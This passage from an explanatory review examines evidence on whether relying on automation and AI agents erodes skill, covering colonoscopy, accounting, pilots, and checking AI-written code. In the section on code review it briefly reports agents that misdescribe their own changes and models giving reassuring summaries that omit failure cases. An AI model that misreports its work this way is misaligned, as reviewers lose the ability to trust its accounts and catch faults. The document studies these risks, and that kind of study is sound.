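Sankaranarayanan based the gate on two related effects from psychology. The generation effect is that people remember material better when they have to produce it than when they read it. In a typical experiment, some people read pairs of words, others fill in missing letters in the second word of each pair, and everyone then takes a memory test. The self-explanation effect is that learners who explain material to themselves learn more than those who only study it. In 1989, Michelene Chi and colleagues recorded students talking through worked physics examples and found that the better problem solvers explained more of the steps to themselves. They may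 have explained more because they were better students, so experiments that tell some learners to explain are stronger evidence.

Both effects favour engineers who write the code themselves, but the laboratory tasks test things like remembering a word, which is different from understanding why a lock in a program would fail. The comparison group in these experiments also usually reads or studies the material without help, whereas an engineer could read an agent's explanation and ask it questions.

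Other research suggests that whether people intend to learn matters as much as who does the work. Oertel and colleagues describe three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, each with 172 people, in which relying on a tool improved performance on the task but lowered scores on an unexpected memory test. When people knew about the test and had to rely on the tool anyway, the loss almost disappeared. An engineer who expects a colleague to ask about a change tomorrow might therefore learn it well enough from an agent's description. But Shen and Tamkin told their participants to expect a quiz, and the AI group still learned less, perhaps because participants had also been told to hurry.

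The memory results from the programming experiments fit the generation effect. When Oertel and colleagues asked people how they had found each fault, people said they remembered the original for 59% of the faults they found in code they had written, and for 34% in code they had generated with AI. These results are about writing code, though, and an engineer who lets an agent write the code and then writes the description has produced only the description.

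In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students with AI spent about five percentage points less of their time writing and about four more reading and searching, and they learned more. This shows that some time spent writing teaches less than the reading it displaces. It doesn't show that writing is useless, because the shift was small and the students still had to hand in an essay.

The explanation gate is the closest thing to a test of the engineers' claim, and it supports one part of it quite well. One participant was about to accept the AI's code when the question made them realise they didn't know why it worked. Laravel wants authors to find that kind of gap before they open a pull request. But the gate needed strict marking, since 62% of the explanations it rejected merely repeated the prompt or the names in the code. If a team requires a handwritten description and nobody sends back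 the empty ones, many authors will probably write something similar and learn nothing from it.

These experiments make it plausible that having to explain code helps people understand it, but they don't show that writing the explanation is better than answering hard questions about it. None of them tests this directly. A direct test would give engineers the same agent-written change and have some describe it, some read the agent's description, and some answer a colleague's questions about it. A month later, all of them would have to modify the code.

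### Experienced people and familiar code

Everyone in these programming experiments was working with a library or framework that was new to them, or on a program they had only just started. The results show fairly consistently that people who hand such work to an AI know less about it afterwards, at least for the next hour. They don't show that an engineer with fifteen years in payments loses anything by letting an agent write another retry scheme, because that engineer has much less left to learn from writing it.

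Anthropic also suggests in its summary that AI may speed up work people know well while slowing down the learning of something new. It cites its earlier finding that AI can speed up some tasks by 80% when people already have the skills. Experts may even learn more from AI than beginners do. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which using an AI drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. An expert can presumably tell which parts of a draft are worth copying. Sankaranarayanan likewise expects that an explanation gate might only annoy experienced programmers.

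However, an engineer's knowledge of familiar code goes out of date as the code changes. If agents write thirty changes to the payment service in a month, even its most experienced engineer starts out unfamiliar with all thirty. Results from Balepur and colleagues and from Oertel and colleagues suggest that the engineer will know each of them a little less well than a change written by hand. These small gaps might add up until nobody can understand the service, or they might close as the engineer tracks down bugs and answers colleagues' questions. Finding out would take months, and none of the randomised experiments described here followed people for longer than about a week.

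## Do experienced workers lose skills they already have?

Some doctors, accountants and pilots had worked with automation for months or years before researchers looked at how they managed without it.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove growths. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen, and across 20 randomised trials they raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points.

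Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The centres were in a larger trial that switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared only procedures done without AI, and left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the system arrived.

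In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they found at least one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for this 6-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it, but the true fall could be small. Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

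Budzyń and colleagues call this deskilling, though they mean skill erosion. They suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused when they decide alone. An earlier experiment by another team found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the AI was on. The doctors may have been waiting for it to mark something instead of searching for themselves.

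### What else changed that winter

A before-and-after comparison works only if little else changes in between. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme. The centres filled the free slots with patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study period rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, a professor of clinical AI suggested that busier and more tired doctors might have missed more growths. The doctors' total workload may not have doubled, because the new patients took slots that would have gone to screening patients. But the suspension makes it more likely that the two groups of patients differed.

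The later patients were slightly younger than the earlier ones, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and 45% of them were men, up from 38%. Men tend to have more adenomas, so the higher share of men should have raised the detection rate, as Budzyń and colleagues point out. But younger patients tend to have fewer, and the researchers adjusted for age only by dividing patients into those under 60 and those 60 or over. They also didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come in. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), by a gastroenterologist at Stanford, argues that some differences between the groups probably remain after adjustment.

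Zhou also criticises the lack of data on withdrawal times, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. Doctors who hurry tend to find less. If these doctors had only got quicker, they may not have lost any ability and could fix the problem by slowing down.

The fall was also uneven. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest drops, and one fell 12 points from 39.7%. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Unusually high scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones even when nobody's skill has changed, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could explain some of the decline at the centres that started highest.

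*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of evidence on AI and human skill, finds the result hard to reconcile with the study's secondary outcomes, which did not fall significantly. This objection is weak for one of those outcomes, the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy. That number fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about a fifth, similar to the fall in the detection rate, and the change narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.071). The objection is stronger for advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer. Doctors found 0.062 of these per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after. But this comparison rests on only about 50 advanced adenomas before and 40 after, so it could miss a moderate decline.

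In the later period, doctors had a detection rate of 25.3% in procedures done with the AI, lower than their rate without it a few months earlier. If the AI helped them as much as it did in the randomised trials, something else must have lowered the rate in these procedures too. The cause could have been skill erosion or a change in the patients.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. The professor quoted by the Science Media Centre wondered whether the doctors had only changed their habits. A doctor who has got out of the habit of searching might recover it after a reminder, while one who has lost the ability would need retraining. Either way, the effect is the same for a patient whose doctor misses an adenoma on a day without AI.

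In a letter to the journal that published the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably spots growths, doctors may pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel lining or judging which growths matter. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Reallocation is plausible, but the Polish study has no data showing that the doctors got better at anything else.

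Budzyń and two co-authors replied to this and other letters in December 2025. They called their work hypothesis-generating and said the field needs high-quality trials to determine whether the effect is "genuine". They did not discuss the mix of patients or the missing withdrawal times, though the original paper lists both as limitations.

### Two studies that found no loss

One of those co-authors, Yuichi Mori, also worked on a Norwegian trial that reached a different result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The Norwegian figures in the table count patients with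 at least one polyp (a growth of any type) that the doctor judged to be 5 mm or larger, while the Polish figures count patients with at least one adenoma.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors performed about as well after the AI was removed as they had before it was introduced. The inexperienced ones found more while they had the AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they did no better afterwards than at the start.

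Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the Polish one because of timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary, which would make it a bigger problem for people who alternate between working with and without a tool than for people who give it up.

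The Norwegian trial has weaknesses too. Its measure leaves out small growths, which are presumably the easiest to miss, and relies on doctors' estimates of size. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows for a fall to roughly 23%, close to the Polish result. The AI also didn't help the experienced doctors find more while they were using it. They may not have relied on it much, and if so, they had little reason to lose skill.

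*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers three years at one centre. Half of the centre's examination rooms had AI, so its doctors presumably alternated between working with and without it, as in Poland. The study analysed 4,712 colonoscopies and found no decline in detection in those done without AI. Doctors who already had a high detection rate improved, and the others stayed about the same. This counts against the idea that alternating causes the loss of skill. But an editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the research team included developers of the AI. Doctors may also improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

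The evidence from colonoscopy therefore doesn't settle the question. The decline seen in Poland may be real, but only one study has found it. In *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), Mori says that researchers need more studies to confirm the effect, but that people who use AI tools should still be aware of the risk.

### Accountants without their software

The accounting case is much smaller than the colonoscopy studies, but it gives a clearer picture of how people lose a skill. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) interviewed staff at a Finnish accounting services firm of nearly 1,000 people. Part of the work was tracking how clients' machines, vehicles and buildings lose value. In Finland a company may write off an asset at one rate in its accounts and at another for tax, so somebody has to record the difference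 every year, or the mismatch grows and becomes hard to trace.

The firm had software that did all this. An accountant entered an asset's price and the method for writing it off, and the software calculated both sets of figures and produced a report laid out like the official tax form. It followed fixed rules and used no machine learning. The firm used it for over a decade according to the 2018 paper, but for seven years, from 2008 to 2015, according to a longer account of the same case, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023).

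In 2015, managers replaced the software with a general accounting system that couldn't do these calculations, and the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. Months later, the tax agency and clients began asking why the balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had been recording the yearly differences. One accountant said the staff "kind of didn't even know" the old software recorded them, or that anyone had to.

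Even while the firm was choosing the new system, the accountants couldn't list the features they needed because they didn't know everything the old software did. The function that recorded the differences was available, but the firm turned it down as a "luxury feature" because nobody recognised what it was for. A payment team could make the same mistake if it moved to a new system without knowing that the old one used keys to prevent double charges.

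### How reliance feeds on itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the case with a pattern that management theorists call "shifting the burden". For example, a tired person can drink coffee or sleep better. Coffee works at once, but it makes poor sleep easier to ignore, so the person ends up needing more coffee.

The accountants had a tedious and complicated task. They could have made it easier by doing it carefully until they got good at it, but that takes a long time. Relying on the software made it easier immediately. The software was almost always right, so they relaxed, and their attention slipped in three ways:

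- They stopped following what the software was doing. It had a function that explained its calculations, but they rarely opened it.
- They stopped keeping up with tax law. One accountant recalled tuning out during training, because the software would take care of any changes.
- They stopped checking the results. When the tax agency sent questions, another accountant pasted in the answers that the software suggested.

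As the workers' skills faded, the task would have become harder to do by hand, giving them more reason to rely on the software. This caused no trouble while the software was running, so nobody noticed.

A similar process affected the firm as a whole. The software saved time and produced no visible errors, so managers saw no need to enforce training. They made one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules and passing them on, and merely encouraged the others to attend outside courses. That accountant disliked the decision to drop the software and left soon afterwards, so the firm lost much of its remaining knowledge.

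According to this account, a more reliable tool can erode skills more than a less reliable one. Software that made mistakes every month would have kept the accountants alert. Bainbridge expected operators to lose skills for the same reason in industrial plants that rarely needed them to step in.

### How strong the accounting evidence is

The 2018 findings about lost skill rest on interviews with three people. One of them had never done the work by hand before the software arrived, so that person had never developed the skill rather than losing it. The 2023 paper draws on 25 interviews with 16 people, but only a few of them had done this work both with and without the software. The accountant's departure also complicates the evidence, because a firm can lose knowledge when someone resigns even if nobody's skills fade.

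Nobody tested the accountants before the software arrived or after it went, so the evidence consists of their recollections and the errors that came to light. Tax rules also changed every year, so some of what looks like forgetting may be a failure to learn new rules, though that would also have left the accountants unable to do the job. The researchers built their model to fit this one firm. Other accountants told them it was useful and made sense, but that didn't test whether skills usually fade this way.

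The accountants did recover. They worked out the old software's methods from its past reports, studied the law, solved example cases together and wrote manuals. The firm made outside training compulsory and paid the software company's consultants to help with the hardest cases. The firm survived the period, which one manager called "excruciating", and by mid-2017, about two years after the change, skills were clearly improving.

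The accountants' skill was never obsolete, because they were legally responsible for the reports throughout and needed to understand the figures even while the software was producing them correctly. People who favour automation could fairly reply that the software never failed and that the firm caused the trouble by removing it. In *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024), the accounting manager still considers the software highly beneficial and blames his team's complacency.

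### What pilots kept and what they lost

Airline pilots have worked with extensive automation for longer than people in most professions. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control skills were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised them.

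The pilots had more trouble with the reasoning that manual flying requires. Without the map display, some struggled to keep track of the aircraft's position, decide on the next navigation step, or recognise that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks. As Margondai and colleagues summarise the research, automation leaves motor skills largely intact but weakens situation awareness, the diagnosis of failures and decisions about what to do next.

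The study was small and compared different skills in the same pilots at one time. Nobody had tested these pilots before they began using automation, so some may never have been good at navigating without a map. In their reply to the letters about the Polish study, however, Budzyń and two co-authors cite other work on airline pilots as evidence that too much automation had weakened their manual skills. It seems that handling may fade somewhat, and that pilots can't assume their reasoning is intact just because their handling is.

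Regulators have mostly recommended practice. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert that encouraged airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, such as when their workload is low. The agency warned that constant use of automated flight systems could weaken a pilot's ability to recover an aircraft quickly from a dangerous state.

Casner and colleagues' results suggest that practising flying by hand may not be enough to keep a pilot's reasoning skills. A pilot who steers by hand while following the map and the computer's guidance is mainly practising the skill that the pilots in the simulator had kept. To practise the reasoning, a pilot would have to work out the aircraft's position and the next step, then compare the answer with the display. Casner and colleagues thought pilots might keep these reasoning skills by staying actively engaged while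 supervising the automation.

This suggests that a single engineering task often involves both toil and thinking. When pilots handed over steering and navigation, they had less need to keep track of the flight, although airlines hadn't set out to automate their reasoning. When the payment team gives its alerts about stalled charges to an agent, it hands over both the restart, which anyone could relearn quickly, and the diagnosis, which is probably the skill that fades.

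If the comparison holds, having engineers type code that an agent has already designed would do little to preserve their skills. That fits Shen and Tamkin's finding that people who copied the assistant's code by hand learned no more than those who pasted it. Practising diagnosing faults and predicting what a change will do would help engineers more. The comparison is loose, though, because writing code takes a good deal of reasoning and isn't a physical skill like steering. Malouf's experience also counts against the comparison, since he could still design software but couldn't write a simple data structure.

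### What exists for software

The evidence that experienced developers lose skills by using agents is much weaker than the evidence about doctors. A review by Margondai and colleagues describes the evidence on developers as limited to self-reports and industry telemetry, the records that programming tools collect as people work. Telemetry can show how code is changing, but not what developers could do without the tools. The review cites no study that tested experienced developers before they started using agents and again afterwards.

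News coverage can make the evidence sound stronger than it is. The subheading of Lenharo's article says that reliance on AI degrades the abilities of physicians and software engineers. But the software study the article describes, by Shen and Tamkin, tested how people learn a new skill, not whether they lose an old one.

The self-reports are worth taking seriously, but they can be wrong in either direction. The accountants, like Malouf, didn't notice their loss until something exposed it, so others may have lost skills without knowing it. People can also worry about losing skills more than the evidence warrants. Lenharo reports a survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI, which is much more agreement than the colonoscopy studies justify.

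Studies of earlier tools don't settle the matter either. Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, which also declined more steeply over three years. They also cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' skills. They hypothesize that AI might have a different effect because it takes over composing thoughts as well as storing information and calculating.

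A good software study would test how well engineers do typical job tasks without agents, such as finding a fault in a service they maintain. It would repeat the test after months of heavy agent use and compare the results with those of engineers who had used agents less. The test should include faults the engineers don't expect. In the accounting case, the biggest problem was a step the accountants didn't know existed, and a test of familiar tasks would have missed it.

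It would also help to test people again after a few weeks without agents. If their skills return quickly, as Pedersen and colleagues suspect they do in colonoscopy, a team could manage the risk with some warning and a little practice. If recovery takes two years, as it did for the accountants, a team that lost its agents would be in serious trouble. It may already be late to start this research, because many experienced engineers now use agents every day and nobody can measure what they could do before.

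## Do people keep checking work that is usually right?

Engineers can keep their skills and still not use them. If an agent's last two hundred changes were fine, reading the next one closely feels like a waste of time, and the engineer may approve it after a glance. Psychologists have studied this problem for decades in pilots and other people who work with automation, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments.

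Complacency is glancing at a change because the last two hundred were fine. Automation bias is relying on the system's output to answer a question that should have been decided on other evidence. This bias can lead people to miss problems or take the wrong action. On the payment team, a reviewer might approve a faulty change because the AI reviewer raised no objection. Another might follow its advice to delete the payment keys after an hour, despite a comment in the code saying that support staff resend charges days later.

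People become complacent about an automated task when other tasks compete with it for their attention. Parasuraman and Manzey found this in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice doesn't cure it. Automation bias also affects experts, both individually and in teams, and training and instructions did not prevent it. So telling engineers to be careful with an agent's work probably won't help much.

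An experiment published by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in 1993 shows how much divided attention matters. People flew a simple computer simulation for four half-hour sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated system watched the engine gauges for faults. People had to catch any faults the system missed. They caught about 82% of these when the system's reliability changed every ten minutes, but only about 33% when it stayed constant. When they only had to watch the gauges, they caught almost all of them in both conditions.

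An engineer directing six agents is in a similar position to the people who had to steer. But reviewing a change is a separate task with a beginning and an end, so it may hold attention better than watching a row of gauges.

### When errors become rare

Complacency means checking too little, so whether a reviewer is complacent depends on how much checking is enough. Suppose a reviewer reads ten changes a day for 230 days a year. If one change in 10 contains an error, the reviewer meets an error about once a day, and each one gives them a reason to keep reading closely and practice in spotting errors. If one change in 1,000 contains an error, the reviewer meets one about every five months and has about a one in ten chance of seeing none in a whole year.

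That assumes the reviewer catches every error. Someone who catches one in five would find an error about once every two years, and might reasonably conclude that the agent gets one change in 5,000 wrong. A missed error looks like correct work until something breaks, so careless checking makes an agent seem more reliable than it is.

It also makes sense to check less when errors are rare. The value of a check is the chance that the change contains an error, times the cost of missing it, times the chance that the reviewer spots it. Suppose a check takes 15 minutes and costs the team $25, a minor bug that reaches customers costs $1,000 to fix, and a bug that charges customers twice costs $100,000.

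| Changes with an error | Cost of a missed error | Value of a check that always works | Value of a check that catches one error in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $1,000 | $100 | $20 |
| 1 in 10 | $100,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | $1 | $0.20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100,000 | $100 | $20 |

With the better agent, reading a change that could only cause a minor bug costs $25 and saves $1, so skipping it is sensible. Reading a change to the payment code is still worth the money if the reviewer catches at least a quarter of the errors. A reviewer who has stopped paying attention may catch fewer than that, and then the review costs more than it saves. The team still has the same risk of charging customers twice, even though someone has signed off on the change.

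Real teams rarely know any of these numbers. The errors that remain as an agent improves may also be harder to spot than its earlier ones.

### What office workers say about checking

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week. The respondents described 936 real uses, from writing code to drafting emails, and reported thinking critically in 555 of them, or 59%.

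People who trusted the AI more with a task were less likely to report thinking critically about it. The odds that they did were roughly half as high for each extra point of confidence in the AI on a five-point scale, and about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task. Some people had little opportunity to check. A salesperson with a daily quota said they "don't have much room to ponder over the result", and 58 people described obstacles to judging the output, such as not knowing the subject well enough.

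This could be complacency or sensible trust. Fifty-five people said they hadn't thought critically because the task was trivial, such as summarising the minutes of a meeting. Nobody checked whether the AI's answers were right, so the survey can't show whether people who thought less also missed more errors.

The survey also relies on people noticing and remembering their own thinking. Lee and colleagues found that participants sometimes confused putting less effort into a task with putting less effort into critical thinking, especially when they were happy with the answer. The respondents were mostly young, and all used AI regularly. Each person took the survey only once, so it can't show whether trust in AI reduces thinking or whether people who think less about a task are more willing to trust AI with it.

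### Following answers that are wrong

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which the researchers controlled when an AI was wrong. The 1,372 participants answered seven reasoning questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some questions correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

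In the first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Osmani's figure of 73% is presumably an average across the experiments. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Those who had it got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They were also more confident in their answers (77 out of 100, compared with 65), although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

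The 79.8% probably overstates how much the chatbot misled people. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, so some who followed it would have made the same mistake anyway. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, though it includes people who had access to the chatbot but didn't use it.

Participants also had some reason to trust the chatbot. Chatbots usually get questions like these right, and nobody had warned the participants that this one would be wrong so often. Shaw and Nave themselves say that deferring to an AI is "not inherently irrational".

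The third experiment gave half of its participants a reason to check the chatbot's answers. They earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was correct. When they consulted the chatbot, they rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The experiment combined money and feedback, so we can't tell which of them helped.

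Engineers rarely get feedback this quickly. A failing test reveals a fault within seconds, but a fault that the tests don't cover may not be found for months, and by then the reviewer may not remember the change.

### From writing code to supervising it

Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again six months later, and 95 people answered both surveys. In the second survey, 82% of respondents said they spent less time writing code when they used AI. Of six tasks, code review was the only one they spent more time on average doing, and the increase was tiny. They spent less time on testing.

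The time spent on individual tasks did not change significantly between the two surveys. But when Vella and Blincoe compared time spent creating software (designing, writing and refactoring) with time spent checking it (reviewing, testing and debugging), the balance had moved towards checking (p = 0.006). They propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting it. Respondents might have reported so little extra reviewing because engineers may not think of reading a suggestion and deciding whether to keep it as code review.

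Some engineers became less careful and others more careful. One recalled using the tools "a lot more cautiously with a lot more fact checking" six months earlier. Another was spending more time asking whether the code was correct, secure and easy to maintain. The share of engineers whose biggest worry was maintainability rose from 3% to 19%.

These are perceptions, and they come only from engineers who were still using AI, so the surveys leave out anyone who had given up on the tools. Nearly half of the second group lived in New Zealand. The surveys also predate most of today's agents, which matters for one of Vella and Blincoe's arguments. They cite an experiment by Endsley and Kiris in which people were slower to take over when an automated aid failed, apparently because they had been watching passively. Vella and Blincoe think supervising AI is more active, because an engineer decides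 prompt by prompt what to hand over. That fits a chat assistant, but an agent that works alone for an hour leaves its supervisor with much less to do until the end.

Burelli and colleagues summarise a 2025 study in which developers examined suggestions from an AI less closely than suggestions from a human partner. They also describe a 2024 eye-tracking study in which developers who knew that AI had written some code validated it better but found the work more demanding. Telling reviewers whether AI wrote the code might therefore help, although it will help less once agents write nearly all code.

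In 2026 data on code review, people went through more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code, yet half of the completed Codex pull requests were merged or closed within about a minute. Both could be true if reviewers argue at length over some changes and approve others with little scrutiny. A quick merge may also be reasonable, because the engineer may have read the code in the agent's window before opening the pull request.

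The volume of code makes careful review harder. Stack Overflow's *Coding agents are giving everyone decision fatigue* quotes Pratima Arora of Smartsheet, which sells work-management software, on an engineer who produced seven times as much code as anyone else on her team. The code was good, but the other six people spent most of their time reviewing it. Smartsheet also reports that people edit 80% of AI-generated content before finalising it. That suggests people look at what AI gives them, but the figure comes from a vendor and isn't limited to code, and an edit to the wording doesn't show that anyone checked the substance.

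None of these figures shows how many errors reviewers caught, or how many they missed.

### Whether people know how they are doing

Engineers can't easily judge for themselves whether they check enough. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. For each of 246 tasks in projects they knew well, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

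METR began a follow-up later in 2025 that did not find the slowdown seen in the first trial. In February 2026, it estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for developers who had returned from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, though the margins of error for both figures included no effect. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part or left out tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

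The developers misjudged how long their own work had taken, which is easier to judge than how many errors they had missed. This is only an indirect hint about checking, because the trial measured speed, and today's developers may judge their speed better.

### Engineers who no longer read all the code

Thomas Karpiniec, a software developer with about 18 years' experience, used to believe that everyone on a team needed to read the code. In *PR review when everyone has LLMs* (Karpiniec, 2026), his advice is now to "read some of the code". Whoever writes a change asks an AI model to review it, reads the key parts and skims the rest. The reviewer has to understand the problem and question another AI model about the solution, but often doesn't need to read the code.

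Karpiniec argues that models have become better than people at catching simple faults, and that reviewers help most by noticing mistakes in the design or the product. For much of the work on a well-specified task, Karpiniec trusts GPT-5.6 Sol's code more than their own, and compares the model to a driverless car that has fewer accidents than a human driver. The argument applies only to code where an error does limited damage, which excludes code for aircraft and medical devices.

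Karpiniec mentions that antirez, who created the Redis database, has argued that people don't need to read the code at all. Karpiniec also quotes Willison, who knows that Claude Code will build a standard feature correctly and doesn't review the result, but feels guilty about putting it into production.

Osmani thinks most engineers slip from offloading into surrender without noticing. Karpiniec's reviewer could be doing either. On the payment team, a reviewer will learn something important by asking the model what happens if a retry arrives while the first charge is still running. If the reviewer doesn't think to ask, the model may produce a reassuring summary that leaves this case out.

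The table of costs suggests that both sides can be right about different code. Leaving most low-risk changes unread is sensible if errors are as rare as Karpiniec believes, but leaving changes to the payment code unread would be a mistake. However, Karpiniec bases that estimate on experience, which is a poor guide when errors are rare and some changes go unread. Judging a change also takes skill. The AI users in Shen and Tamkin's experiment fell furthest behind on debugging questions, and Bainbridge warned that people who only monitor a system lose the ability to correct it.

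A team could find out which description fits by looking at how its engineers review code. If their trust fits the error rate, they should read payment code more closely than a change to a help page, and slow down after an agent makes a serious mistake. They should also check some agents' work more closely than others', since Gong and colleagues found that some agents misdescribe their changes far more often. Complacent engineers would skim everything equally, and read less as they got busier.

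The team would also need to know how many faults get through. It could randomly assign changes to full or partial reading, then count the faults from each group that reach customers. This takes many changes when faults are rare. If full reading cut the rate from two faults per 1,000 changes to one, a team would need about 23,500 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible for a large company but not for a small team.

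Planting faults would be quicker. Someone adds known errors to a few changes, counts how many the reviewers catch, and removes the rest. Airport security similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. Ten planted faults are too few to measure a reviewer's catch rate precisely, but enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches eight from one who catches two. The faults must resemble the mistakes agents make, or the results won't show how well reviewers catch real ones.

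### Deciding before seeing the answer

Some designers have tried to prevent overreliance by making people think before they see the AI's answer. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment with 199 people that Buçinca and colleagues published in 2021. One design made people wait for the AI's suggestion, and another made them decide first and then let them change their minds. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with designs like these than with designs that simply explained the AI's reasoning.

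People least liked the designs that worked best. The designs most helped people who already enjoyed thinking hard, and Shaw and Nave found that such people were less likely to consult the chatbot at all. The people who most need a prompt may therefore gain the least from it. The experiment involved simple choices about food, but a reviewer who faces thirty pull requests in a day may start typing anything to get past the prompt. Many people in Sankaranarayanan's experiment did much the same when they had to explain their code, and a strict marker had to send them back.

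In code review, the equivalent would be to write down what could go wrong with a change before opening the AI reviewer's report. A reviewer on the payment team might write "the customer pays twice if two attempts overlap" and then check whether the report mentions it. This takes a minute or two and doesn't require reading every line. The team can later compare these notes, written without help, with the faults that turned up.

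## Who learns the trade when machines do the beginners' work?

A reviewer has to know what usually goes wrong in order to write down what could go wrong with a change. Most of today's reviewers learned this by doing beginners' work, such as small fixes, tests and routine alerts. Agents now do much of that work. How much this matters depends on what is left of the job and whether anyone still has a reason to teach it to newcomers.

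### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Braverman thought employers would use machines to take the skill out of jobs. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the result depends on which tasks the machine takes over. If it takes over a job's easiest tasks, the harder ones remain and fewer people are qualified to do them, so pay rises and the number of jobs falls. If it takes over the hardest tasks, the job is deskilled and more people can do what remains, so pay falls and the number of jobs rises.

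Autor and Thompson's main example is two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problems that need specialist knowledge. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks, such as computing prices and checking stock against specifications, and kept counting, stocking and weighing.

| Occupation | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Pay, 1980 | Pay, 2018 |
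|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

To test the idea more widely, Autor and Thompson compared official American job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 across 303 occupations. They scored each task by its vocabulary, on the theory that descriptions of expert work contain rare words that belong to one field, such as "conduit". The score is crude. For example, it rates executives too low because their job descriptions are vague.

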